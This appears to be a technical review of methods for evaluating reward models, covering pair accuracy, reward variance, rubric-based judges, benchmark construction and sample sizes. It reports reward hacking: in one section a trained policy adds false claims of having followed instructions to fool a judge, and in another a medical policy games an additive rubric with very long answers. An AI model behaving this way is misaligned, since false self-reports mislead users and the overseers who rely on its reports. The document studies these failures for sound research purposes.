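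For the two Llama policies, a developer who picked the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have chosen GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which produced the largest gain for both. Picking by plain accuracy would have led to Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose gain fell short of the best by 26 percent for the 3B policy and 18 percent for the 1B policy. But the harm-aware scores of these two reward models differed by only two prompts out of 500 in one case and four in the other. For OLMo, picking by harm-aware accuracy instead of plain accuracy would have increased the shortfall from 16 to 22 percent.

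None of the measures predicted the worst failure. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for OLMo but made the Llama 1B policy much worse. In comparisons judged by a GPT model, the trained Llama policy won only 0.9 percent of the time against its untrained version. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8 percent of the pairs correctly, better than seven of the other reward models. Plain accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not depend on the policy being trained, so it could not have distinguished the two cases. Harm-aware accuracy does depend on the policy, but the reward model's score for Llama 1B was in the middle of the group.

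On the Llama 3B policy, win rates under the GPT judge also did not increase with reward-model accuracy. The most accurate of the 13 reward models produced the lowest win rate, 64.6 percent, and the least accurate produced the highest, 76.9 percent.

#### The choice of true reward

The correlations depend heavily on which model supplies the true rewards. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for the Llama 1B policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in place of ArmoRM. The published scores from this repeat give a correlation of 0.76 for plain accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy.

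Part of this increase arises because five of the 13 reward models in that version belong to the same Skywork series as the new reference model. These five have the highest harm-aware accuracies and produced the largest gains. Without them, the correlations drop to 0.51 and 0.67, though only eight reward models remain. Accuracy can look more predictive than it is when the reference model is closely related to some of the reward models under test.

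### Does probability weighting support on-policy pairs?

A simple argument for on-policy pairs is that accuracy is a poor predictor of training results because it includes errors on responses the policy would never write. If so, giving those responses less weight should make it a clearly better predictor.

In the main experiment, weighting raised four of the eight correlations and lowered the other four. It raised all four in two further experiments with the Llama 1B policy, including the one with the Skywork reference model. Weighting may therefore help a little in some settings. But with ArmoRM as the true reward, accuracy still predicted poorly after weighting, and Shang and colleagues conclude that improbable responses are not a main cause.

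One reason may be that, as in the worked example, weighting by probability emphasizes the near-tied pair of A and B, which matters most at the start of training, and gives almost no weight to C, which determines how good the policy can eventually become. An evaluation set of the initial policy's responses has the same problem.

This is still indirect evidence about on-policy pairs. The per-token weights are mild, and the responses in UltraFeedback came from other models. Weighting can favor the responses most like the policy's own, but it can't add mistakes that only this policy makes. Wen and colleagues did sample test responses from the policy itself, and they found at most a small advantage for PPO.

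Harm-aware accuracy needs samples from the policy to estimate an average score, but they don't have to be labeled or paired. For both Llama policies in the main experiment, using on-policy responses this way improved prediction more than probability weighting did.

### Training prompts and RewardBench 2

For all four policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. For OLMo, it ranked the reward models in nearly the reverse order of their gains. The top scorer on RewardBench 2 in this experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, produced gains between 6 and 28 percent smaller than the best available, depending on the policy.

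Shang and colleagues take this as evidence that the test prompts should resemble the training prompts. That is a reasonable precaution, but RewardBench 2 also has different responses from UltraFeedback, and three rejected responses per item instead of one. ArmoRM labelled both sets, so a difference in labellers can't explain the result. Using the same models to write new responses to both the training prompts and the RewardBench 2 prompts would isolate the effect of the prompts.

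One of the additional datasets, WildChat-IF-On-Policy-8B, looks like a direct test of on-policy pairs. It comes from the Tulu project, and Shang and colleagues used it to train and test with the Llama 1B policy. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes adding prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with chosen and rejected responses from the project's own pipeline. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), that pipeline uses GPT-4o to score several models' responses, and the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response. The project used the resulting pairs to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT.

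The "8B" in the dataset's name therefore probably refers to an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, which would make the pairs off-policy for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On this dataset, all four accuracy measures correlated slightly negatively with the gains (from −0.26 to −0.07). The gains varied about as much between repeated runs as between most of the reward models, so there was little for any measure to predict.

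### Reward variance

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues capture this with reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the responses a policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Two reward models can rank every response identically and still have very different variances. Suppose a policy writes responses D and E half the time each. One reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.8, and the other 0.49 and 0.51. Both also give 0 and 1 to two responses that the policy almost never writes, so their scores cover the same range.

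| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of D and E | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Initial rate at which E's logit gains on D's | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The second reward model has the same accuracy, but the policy initially learns from it 30 times more slowly. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for language models that write one token at a time, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power of −1/3. The variances of the two reward models above differ by a factor of 900, so their lower bounds differ by a factor of about 10.

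Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance, but it is not an easy fix because it also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient with a limited number of samples. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, scaling the scores did not change the results.

#### A test with Pythia 2.8B

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with the five reward models they built from different shares of on-policy pairs, and with a sixth that ranked everything correctly but had compressed scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance. They also trained the policy on the true reward, which again came from ArmoRM.

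| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Correct ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the training prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. These figures depend strongly on the reward model with compressed scores, which the researchers designed to have perfect accuracy but low variance. Without that model, accuracy would probably look more useful.

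In the first two passes, an imperfect reward model improved the policy faster than the true reward did. But true quality then levels off sooner than with the true reward, and may fall as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

We can't tell from the five ordinary reward models whether variance or on-policy accuracy matters more, because both rise with the share of on-policy training pairs. Razin and colleagues observe that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained the policy poorly. This fits the argument for on-policy testing, but those reward models also had lower variance.

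High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment, with public reward models and several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the fastest rise in its own score. But it did not produce the largest gain in true reward, because its rankings were too inaccurate.

The initial reward variance can also be a poor guide, because the variance changes during training. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response starts with a probability of 0.05 and has a reward of 1. A mediocre response starts with a probability of 0.5 and has a reward of 0.8, and three bad responses share the remaining probability and each have a reward of −1. The initial variance is 0.82 with these correct scores and 0.19 if the mediocre response is also scored −1. Yet the policy learns the best response sooner with the lower initial variance, because with the correct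 scores it soon writes the mediocre response almost every time and the variance collapses.

Some reward models fail even though the policy learns from them quickly. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with two judges that had similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average result on general, science, code and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Low reward variance is unlikely to have caused the collapse, since the policy's reward kept rising.

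A developer can measure reward variance before training by sampling several responses to each training prompt from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. This needs no labels, so it takes much less work than building on-policy comparison pairs. It can show that the reward model barely separates the policy's responses, but checking whether the model scores better responses higher still requires labelled pairs.

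## What changes when the reward model is given a written criterion?

A written criterion states what a reward model should look for. To test whether the model uses it, the two responses must be otherwise about equally good, and in many benchmarks they aren't. When two researchers trained policies with four reward models that write their own criteria, the reward models that ranked pairs more accurately usually produced better policies. One reward model was an exception. It ranked pairs more accurately than another whose policy improved, but its own policy was worse after training than before.

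### Rules, principles and rubrics

An ordinary reward model learns what people prefer only from its training data. Some newer reward models and AI judges also take a written criterion $c$ as input, so the score becomes $r(x,y,c)$. The criterion can be a rule a program can check, such as a word limit, or a principle that calls for judgment, such as "prefer concise answers". A rubric is a list of criteria. Developers can write the criteria themselves or have a language model derive them from the prompt.

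*RLBFF* (2025) describes a simple version. Its reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, then predicts whether the response meets the principle. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x,y,c)$$

This reward model scored 80.5 percent on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the richer style. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data scored 64.2 percent. The gap between easy and hard scores shrank from 25 points to 5. With one fixed principle for every test pair, the hard score was still 79.6 percent, so most of the gain probably came from training on many principles, not from choosing the right one for each test pair.

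### Pairs matched on everything but the criterion

Suppose the response that meets the criterion is also better in general in a share $m$ of pairs. A reward model that ignores the criterion and identifies the generally better response with accuracy $a$ will score

$$A = m\,a + (1-m)(1-a)$$

Suppose a reward model ignores the criterion and picks the generally better response with accuracy $a$, and the criterion also favors that response in a fraction $m$ of pairs. With $m = 0.95$ and $a = 0.94$, the model scores 90 percent. With $m = 0.5$, it scores 50 percent however good it is at judging general quality. A useful pair therefore differs on the stated criterion and matches in everything else.

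PrincipleBench, the benchmark from *RLBFF*, illustrates the problem. It has 487 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, in which all three annotators agreed that one response met a principle and the other didn't. Its principles include clarity, accuracy and avoiding repetition, which people generally like anyway. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model not built to take a principle, scored 89.7 percent. The reward model described above, which reads the principle, scored 91.6 percent, a lead of about nine pairs. The best model that reasons about the principle before judging scored 83.8 percent.

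A benchmark builder can check whether the pairs test use of the criterion by hiding it and running the test again. If accuracy barely falls, the pairs mostly measure general quality. A stronger design would use the same two responses twice, with criteria that favour opposite responses, such as brevity and detail. A reward model that ignores the criterion would get exactly one of the two rankings right.

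### A tidier response that breaks the rule

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the two qualities conflict. A user asks for a college with open enrollment and regional accreditation, and wants the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times in the reply. Neither response names a college, and both ask about the user's preferences. Response A is plain text with 16 p's. Response B is longer, puts its questions in a bold bulleted list and has 13 p's. The expert label favours A.

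Liu and Wang's reward model, ReVeR, first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It divides the rubric into hard rules, which score 0 or 1, and principles, which score from 0 to 100. A judge then scores each response separately and can run Python code to check it. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and averages $\bar{p}$ on the principles, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so good style can never make up for a broken hard rule. For this prompt, the scores were:

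| Criterion | Type | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable college | hard rule | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids two forbidden words | hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| Has at least 15 p's | hard rule | 1 | 0 |
| Makes no false claims about the college | hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| Reads as a coherent recommendation | principle | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3.10** | **2.00** |

ReVeR preferred A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, an earlier reward model, wrote almost the same rule about the letter but judged by reading alone. It preferred B every time, and in one verdict it stated that only B had enough p's.

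The pair isn't perfectly matched, since the experts' rubric also asks for continuous text without lists. Editing A would give a closer match. Changing "perfect" to "ideal" and "primarily" to "mainly" leaves A with 14 p's, which breaks the rule and changes almost nothing else.

### Precise Instruction Following and Focus

The Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2 applies this idea to 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues took real users' questions and added a constraint to each, such as "use an emoji at the end of every sentence". Programs checked which responses met the constraint. Each item has one response that meets it and three that don't, and one model wrote all four.

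All four responses come from one model because these prompts have two goals, answering the question and obeying the constraint. If a weak model obeyed the constraint and a strong one didn't, it would be unclear which response was better. Using one model keeps the general quality of the responses roughly equal. Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the chosen response, and dropped constraints that usually did, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

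The Focus subset has 495 items and tests whether a response answers the question. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts became the rejected responses. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one rejected response describes the bombings' long-term environmental effects. The response may be well written, but nearly every sentence shows that it answers a different question.

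| Result for the 21 top models listed | Precise Instruction Following | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| Median score | 45.0% | 94.2% |
| Lowest score | 35.0% | 80.5% |
| Models above 55% | 3 | 21 |
| Models above 95% | 0 | 10 |

Random guessing scores 25 percent on both the Precise Instruction Following and Focus subsets. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads both, but the rankings otherwise have little in common, with a rank correlation of about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro is second on Precise Instruction Following and last on Focus. The difference in difficulty may be partly because the broken constraints in Precise Instruction Following are natural failures, while the off-topic answers in Focus are induced.

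A more likely reason is that many constraints require counting or checking every sentence, which is hard to do by reading. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined an AI judge's overall score with a rubric score and the results of programs written in advance for each prompt to check responses. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge, this raised accuracy on Precise Instruction Following from 61.8 to 71.0 percent, above the best score in the table. Accuracy on Focus rose from 77.7 to 82.7 percent, still well below the leading reward models.

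### ReVeR's pair accuracy and trained policies

Liu and Wang also tested ReVeR on two more sets of instruction-following pairs, which they call IFEval and IFBench. They don't describe how these pairs were made, but they follow the evaluation in *OpenRubrics* (2025). *OpenRubrics* takes the IFEval pairs from the half of Preference Proxy Evaluations where one model wrote both responses to each question. The IFBench pairs come from a dataset by Peng and colleagues, which is unrelated to the benchmark, also called IFBench, that supplied the constraints for Precise Instruction Following.

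Access to code made a large difference on the IFEval pairs. Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges that only read the responses scored between 60.2 and 63.2 percent. Qwen3.5-4B, with no training as a judge, scored 70.7 percent using ReVeR's procedure and a Python interpreter. Training the model on a stronger model's rubrics and judgments raised this to 81.4 percent for ReVeR (SFT). Further reinforcement learning for the rubric writer raised it to 83.3 percent for ReVeR (G-RL).

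Liu and Wang then used four reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with DPO and once with GRPO. The last two columns show each policy's average on three instruction-following tests and one chat test. The starting policy scored 53.9.

| Reward model | IFEval pairs | IFBench pairs | Precise Instruction Following | Focus | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
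| Rubric-RM-8B | 67.0% | 65.4% | 34.4% | 82.2% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 70.8% | 65.9% | 41.9% | 89.4% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR (SFT) | 81.4% | 73.8% | 51.5% | 75.3% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR (G-RL) | 83.3% | 75.9% | 55.0% | 69.6% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

The orderings agree only in part. All three instruction-following sets rank the reward models in the order shown, from worst to best. The DPO results swap the top two, and the GRPO results swap the bottom two. With four reward models, a random ordering would match the instruction-following order at least this closely one time in six. Focus ranks the models in the reverse of the GRPO order.

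Agreement is better when the pairs and the policy test measure the same skill. The DPO-trained policies scored 78.9, 80.3, 81.7 and 82.3 on IFEval, in the same order as the reward models' accuracy on IFEval pairs. The pairs and the policy test both use IFEval's questions, which may have improved the agreement.

#### A policy that praised its own compliance

Seven of the eight training runs raised the policy's average score. The other, GRPO with Rubric-ARM-8B, lowered it by 2.1 points. In that run, the policy's accuracy on MulDimIF, a test with several kinds of constraint, fell from 51.7 to 39.3 percent. But its score on the chat test rose by 9.1 points, or 2.5 after correcting for style.

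The policy had learned to add statements about its own work. Of its 541 responses to IFEval, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. The starting policy wrote 10 such endings and one such claim. The policy recovered 12 points under looser IFEval scoring that ignored first and last lines and bold or italic formatting, so text added around the answer caused many of its failures. A judge that only reads the response can believe a false claim of compliance, but the claim doesn't affect a program that counts words.

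On-policy pairs would probably not have exposed this weakness before training, because only one in 541 of the starting policy's responses made such a claim. DPO gave the policy less opportunity to learn to exploit it, because all the training pairs came from the starting policy's responses. With the same reward model, DPO raised the average by 1.6 points. A benchmark builder who suspects this flaw could add a false claim of compliance to a response that breaks a rule, then check whether the score rises.

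Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The reward models also differ in more than accuracy. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM compare two responses at a time, and their verdicts need an extra step to become rewards for GRPO. Xu, Liu and colleagues, who developed Rubric-ARM, report in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) that it significantly improved policies in offline and online reinforcement learning. The failure may therefore depend on the training setup.

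This reversal did not occur with best-of-N selection. When choosing among 16 responses from the untrained policy, both versions of ReVeR reached 85.1 percent on IFEval, 3.7 points above the best rival reward model and 9.8 points above a single response.

#### Requirements that a pair cannot test

If both responses in a pair meet a requirement, comparing them doesn't test whether the rubric includes it. Suppose a user wants a reply in Spanish and both responses are in Spanish. A rubric that omits the language requirement ranks the pair just as well, but a policy trained with that rubric could switch to English without losing reward.

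Reinforcement learning rewarded ReVeR's rubric writer whenever its rubric ranked the preferred response first. Average pair accuracy rose from 68.1 to 69.1 percent, but the rubrics became less similar to those that experts had written for the same prompts. On instruction-following prompts, their F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Many of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, including one that a response be entirely in Spanish. Policies trained with the newer rubrics also scored lower on MulDimIF, by 2.2 points with DPO and 3.1 with GRPO.

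### Other benchmarks with written criteria

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 either supply a principle or rubric with each test item or evaluate judges that write their own. They differ in how well they control for general quality.

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced RABench, built from 50 principles and prompts taken from RewardBench. Ten language models answered each prompt after being told to follow a principle. Four AI models ranked the answers, and two people checked each combined ranking. Stronger models are probably better at following principles, so a reward model can get part of the ranking right by judging general quality alone. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from their reward model's training and testing, its accuracy fell from 81.9 to 67.4 percent, still well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 82.5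 percent, but it was also one of the four models that ranked the answers.

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected comparison pairs with misleading surface features and added expert rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) names HelpSteer3, Preference Proxy Evaluations and RewardBench 2 among the sources of these pairs, so a RubricBench score isn't fully independent of scores on those benchmarks. In Liu and Wang's tests, the reasoning judge RRM-32B scored 94.7 percent on RewardBench's Chat section but 39.9 percent on RubricBench's chat pairs.

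*OpenRubrics* adapts two instruction-following tests, FollowBench and InfoBench, by pairing two responses from the same Qwen3 model, one that meets every constraint and one that breaks at least one.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the responses | Control for general quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipleBench | 487 pairs | HelpSteer3 | None beyond the choice of principle |
| RABench | 1,002 rankings, equal to 31,806 pairs | Ten models of varying strength | None |
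| RubricBench | 1,147 pairs | Several existing datasets | Selects pairs with misleading surface features |
| FollowBench and InfoBench pairs | not stated | One Qwen3 model per pair | Same author for both responses |

Few training runs have tested whether such scores predict the quality of the trained policy. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two reward models, their own and one from the Skywork series. Theirs produced the better policy, but two reward models are too few to establish a correlation, and only theirs was designed to use the written principle. *OpenRubrics* compares policies trained with DPO using several reward models. Its own reward model gave the best IFEval result, 79.5 against 76.0 for both Skywork and ArmoRM, but the paper doesn't report how accurately those two rank its test pairs. Weng and colleagues used their combined reward to train four policies, which improved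 by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average. Those gains are measured from each policy's starting point, so they don't show whether a lower-scoring reward would have produced less improvement.

Liu and Wang's four reward models also provide a small test of RubricBench. On its 123 instruction-following prompts, the reward models rank in the same order as their GRPO-trained policies, with Rubric-ARM last, but Rubric-ARM trails Rubric-RM by only about four prompts. JudgeBench's reasoning pairs give the same order, with Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM 0.2 points apart. With eleven sets of scores, one or two may match the training results by chance.

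### Editing the policy's own answers

A reward can also fail when the criteria are sensible but the policy can trade one against another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a reward that adds up points from a rubric. The policy's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in long text.

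The researchers edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases, making one kind of change at a time, and measured how the reward changed. Each original and its edited version form a close pair based on the policy's own writing. They compared the additive reward with their alternative, ProRubric, which groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

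| Edit | Change in additive reward | Change in ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a medical item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase with the same meaning changed either reward by about 1 point, so the additive reward was barely sensitive to the loss of the most important advice. After training, the ProRubric policy scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, above the additive policy's 26.0 but far below the untrained policy's score.

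The edits ranked the two rewards correctly and showed the size of each incentive, which ranking accuracy does not measure. But the researchers modelled the edits on what trained policies do, so the experiment shows that close pairs can detect a known weakness and leaves untested whether they would have revealed an unknown one.

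## How many pairs and responses are needed, and when do they go stale?

Telling two good reward models apart can take thousands of labelled close pairs. A developer who labels only the pairs that the two models rank differently may need fewer than 200. Labels on the starting policy's responses lose value as training changes the policy's output, and researchers have published little on how quickly this happens.

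### Why close pairs need larger samples

If a reward model ranks a share $p$ of $n$ independent items correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2 has 160 items, so a score of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 7.6 points. That is larger than the 5-point gap between this score and the median of the 21 top models.

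When two reward models are scored on separate sets of items, the difference between their scores carries the uncertainty of both. For scores of 62 and 65 percent, the margin of error on the difference shrinks to 3 points at about 2,000 items per model. Even then, a significance test would detect a true 3-point difference only half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 4,000 items per model.

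Close pairs need larger samples because accuracy on them is nearer 50 percent, where $p(1-p)$, and therefore sampling noise, is largest. The accuracy gap between a better and a worse reward model is also small on very close pairs. Suppose two models' errors in the difference between two scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for model A and 1.2 for model B. The last column shows how many items each model must score before the expected accuracy gap equals its 95 percent margin of error.

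| True difference in quality | Model A | Model B | Items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 56.6% | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 66.2% | 1,900 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 79.8% | 590 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 95.2% | 420 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 1,200 |

When one model is simply noisier than the other, moderately hard pairs are the most efficient, because both models are almost always right on very easy pairs. If the models differ mainly in how well they spot small errors, close pairs will show a larger accuracy gap, and fewer will be needed than the table suggests. Random errors in 10 percent of labels shrink every gap by a fifth and raise the required number of pairs by more than half.

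### Testing both models on the same pairs

Testing both reward models on the same pairs usually takes far fewer items. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores. If $b$ is the share that only the first model gets right and $c$ the share that only the second does, the number of pairs needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\big[(b+c)-(b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

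For scores of 65 and 62 percent, $b-c$ is always 0.03, but $b+c$, the share of pairs on which the models disagree, depends on how similar their errors are. Models with unrelated errors would disagree on 46 percent of pairs, and comparing them would still take about 2,000 pairs. If they disagree on 20 percent, 850 pairs are enough, and if they disagree on 10 percent, about 420 are. Both models can be scored on the same labels.

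*Calibrated Decision Rewards* compares trained policies on the same problems. Two policies that answered each of 500 math problems four times differed by 1.3 points, with a paired margin of error of about 1.8 points. Without pairing, the margin would have been at least 2.6 points.

The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but the nine comparisons RM-Bench makes from one pair of responses are not, so they carry much less information than nine separate pairs. A developer can account for this by calculating the margin from how much results vary between prompts.

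### More responses or more prompts?

Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs. With 5,000 labelled responses, a developer could have 2,500 pairs from 2,500 prompts with two responses each, or 10,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts with five responses each.

Wen and colleagues first kept the prompts the same and compared using two responses per prompt with using five. Across the ten reward models they had made by flipping training labels, they correlated several measures of reward-model quality with the share of the possible gain that each optimized policy achieved.

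| Responses and measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two, accuracy | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five, accuracy over all pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Five, Spearman rank correlation | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Five, Chatterjee's ξ (a newer rank correlation) | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Five, calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Using five responses raised the correlation for accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.03, but it cut the error bars by more than half. The main benefit is that the result depends less on which responses are in the set. Calibration error, which measures how far the probabilities implied by the score gaps are from actual accuracy, barely predicted PPO results.

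The larger set in that comparison has two and a half times as many responses, so Wen and colleagues also compared sets with the same total number of responses. More responses per prompt still generally predicted results better than more prompts did. The advantage shrank as the set grew, and beyond about 5,500 responses the correlation approached a ceiling. More responses per prompt also helped with a second policy, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

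#### Equal annotation budgets

People often label responses by comparing two at a time, so the number of comparisons is a fairer measure of labeling effort. Wen and colleagues simulated an annotator who sorts the responses to each prompt through pairwise comparisons. The annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the differences in true reward doubled, so the annotator is right 88 percent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, but only 55 percent when they differ by 0.1.

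With equal budgets, extra responses still helped predict best-of-N results, although the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. They gave no significant advantage for PPO. In their conference slides, Wen and colleagues leave out this difference between best-of-N and PPO and recommend more responses under any fixed budget.

Part of the weaker result comes from a smaller gain in pairs. Sorting five responses takes about seven comparisons and yields ten ranked pairs, so each comparison produces 1.4 pairs instead of 1. Under the equal-response rule, sorting five responses instead of comparing two quadrupled the number of pairs. Noise probably matters too, because one wrong comparison during sorting can put a response on the wrong side of several others. Wen and colleagues added noise and switched to counting comparisons at the same time, and they report only one noise level, so their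 results don't separate the two effects.

### Choosing the pairs that divide two reward models

Only pairs on which two reward models disagree can distinguish them, so a developer can look for those pairs before paying for labels. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ranks reward models using the pairs on which they disagree most.

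They took 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six public benchmarks, rewritten to reduce the chance that a reward model had seen them. Five language models, drawn at random from 20, answered each prompt. Ten reward models scored all 5,000 responses, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B with rescaled scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the method selects the pair that maximizes

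$$\Big|\big[s_A(x,y_1)-s_A(x,y_2)\big]-\big[s_B(x,y_1)-s_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|$$

A pair's value is the absolute difference between the score gaps that two reward models give its responses. If model A scores the responses 0.9 and 0.3 while model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the value is $|0.6-(-0.3)| = 0.9$. Luo and colleagues kept the ten highest-valued pairs for each of the 45 match-ups between reward models. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better in each of the 450 pairs. Judging every possible pair would have taken 10,000 verdicts.

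Five runs with different prompts and responses gave nearly the same ranking, whereas rankings from ten randomly chosen pairs per match-up varied much more. Five selected pairs per match-up (225 judgments in total) gave almost the same ranking as 100 per match-up.

The ranking also differed greatly from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the published results on that benchmark, came last of the ten and agreed with the judge on 24.9 percent of its selected pairs. An older model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first with 91.6 percent. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well the newer model handles unfamiliar prompts.

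The new ranking may not be the better guide to training. Luo and colleagues did not train policies with the ten reward models. When Frick and colleagues trained a policy with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, it did no better than the starting policy, while ArmoRM, fifth in the new ranking, produced a better one. Some selected pairs also look like matters of taste. In one, both responses correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, and a Skywork model preferred the shorter response while the judge, Claude, preferred the more detailed one. Claude's verdicts matched the majority of three human researchers on 94.5 percent of 200 pairs, so the preference isn't peculiar to Claude, but those researchers may have had similar tastes.

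Rescaling could also affect the order. A single extreme score widens a model's range, so rescaling squeezes its other scores together. The method would then select pairs where that model's opponents have their largest score gaps, and the opponents are likely to be right on those pairs.

#### What accuracy means on selected pairs

When two reward models rank a pair in opposite orders, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on such pairs add up to 100 percent. Two models that each rank 99 percent of ordinary pairs correctly would therefore average 50 percent on their disagreements, as would two poor models. The ten agreement rates that Luo and colleagues report average 49.9 percent. A score of 24.9 percent thus means that the model was usually wrong when it disagreed with the models it was compared with, and its score would change if it were compared with different ones.

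Labelling a random sample of the disagreements keeps the connection to ordinary accuracy. If two models disagree on a share $D$ of all pairs, and the first is right on a share $w$ of those, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_1-\mathrm{Acc}_2 = D\,(2w-1)$$

Suppose two reward models disagree on 20 percent of pairs, and the first is right on 57.5 percent of those and the second on 42.5 percent. The first model's lead in accuracy is $0.2 \times 0.15$, or 3 points. Distinguishing 57.5 from 50 percent takes about 170 labels if the developer labels only the disagreements, and 850 if they label every pair. The formula doesn't work if they label only the most extreme disagreements, because the model that wins those may not win the milder ones.

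### What the different tests cost

| Test | Responses to score | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | about 7,000 | none |
| Maximum-disagreement ranking of ten models | 5,000 | 450 |
| 1,000 new pairs from the policy | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Overoptimization measure in math | 512,000 | none, with an answer key |

A fixed public set is the cheapest because someone else has already paid for the labels. The maximum-disagreement ranking needs more judgments as the number of reward models grows. An eleventh model would add ten match-ups and 100 judgments.

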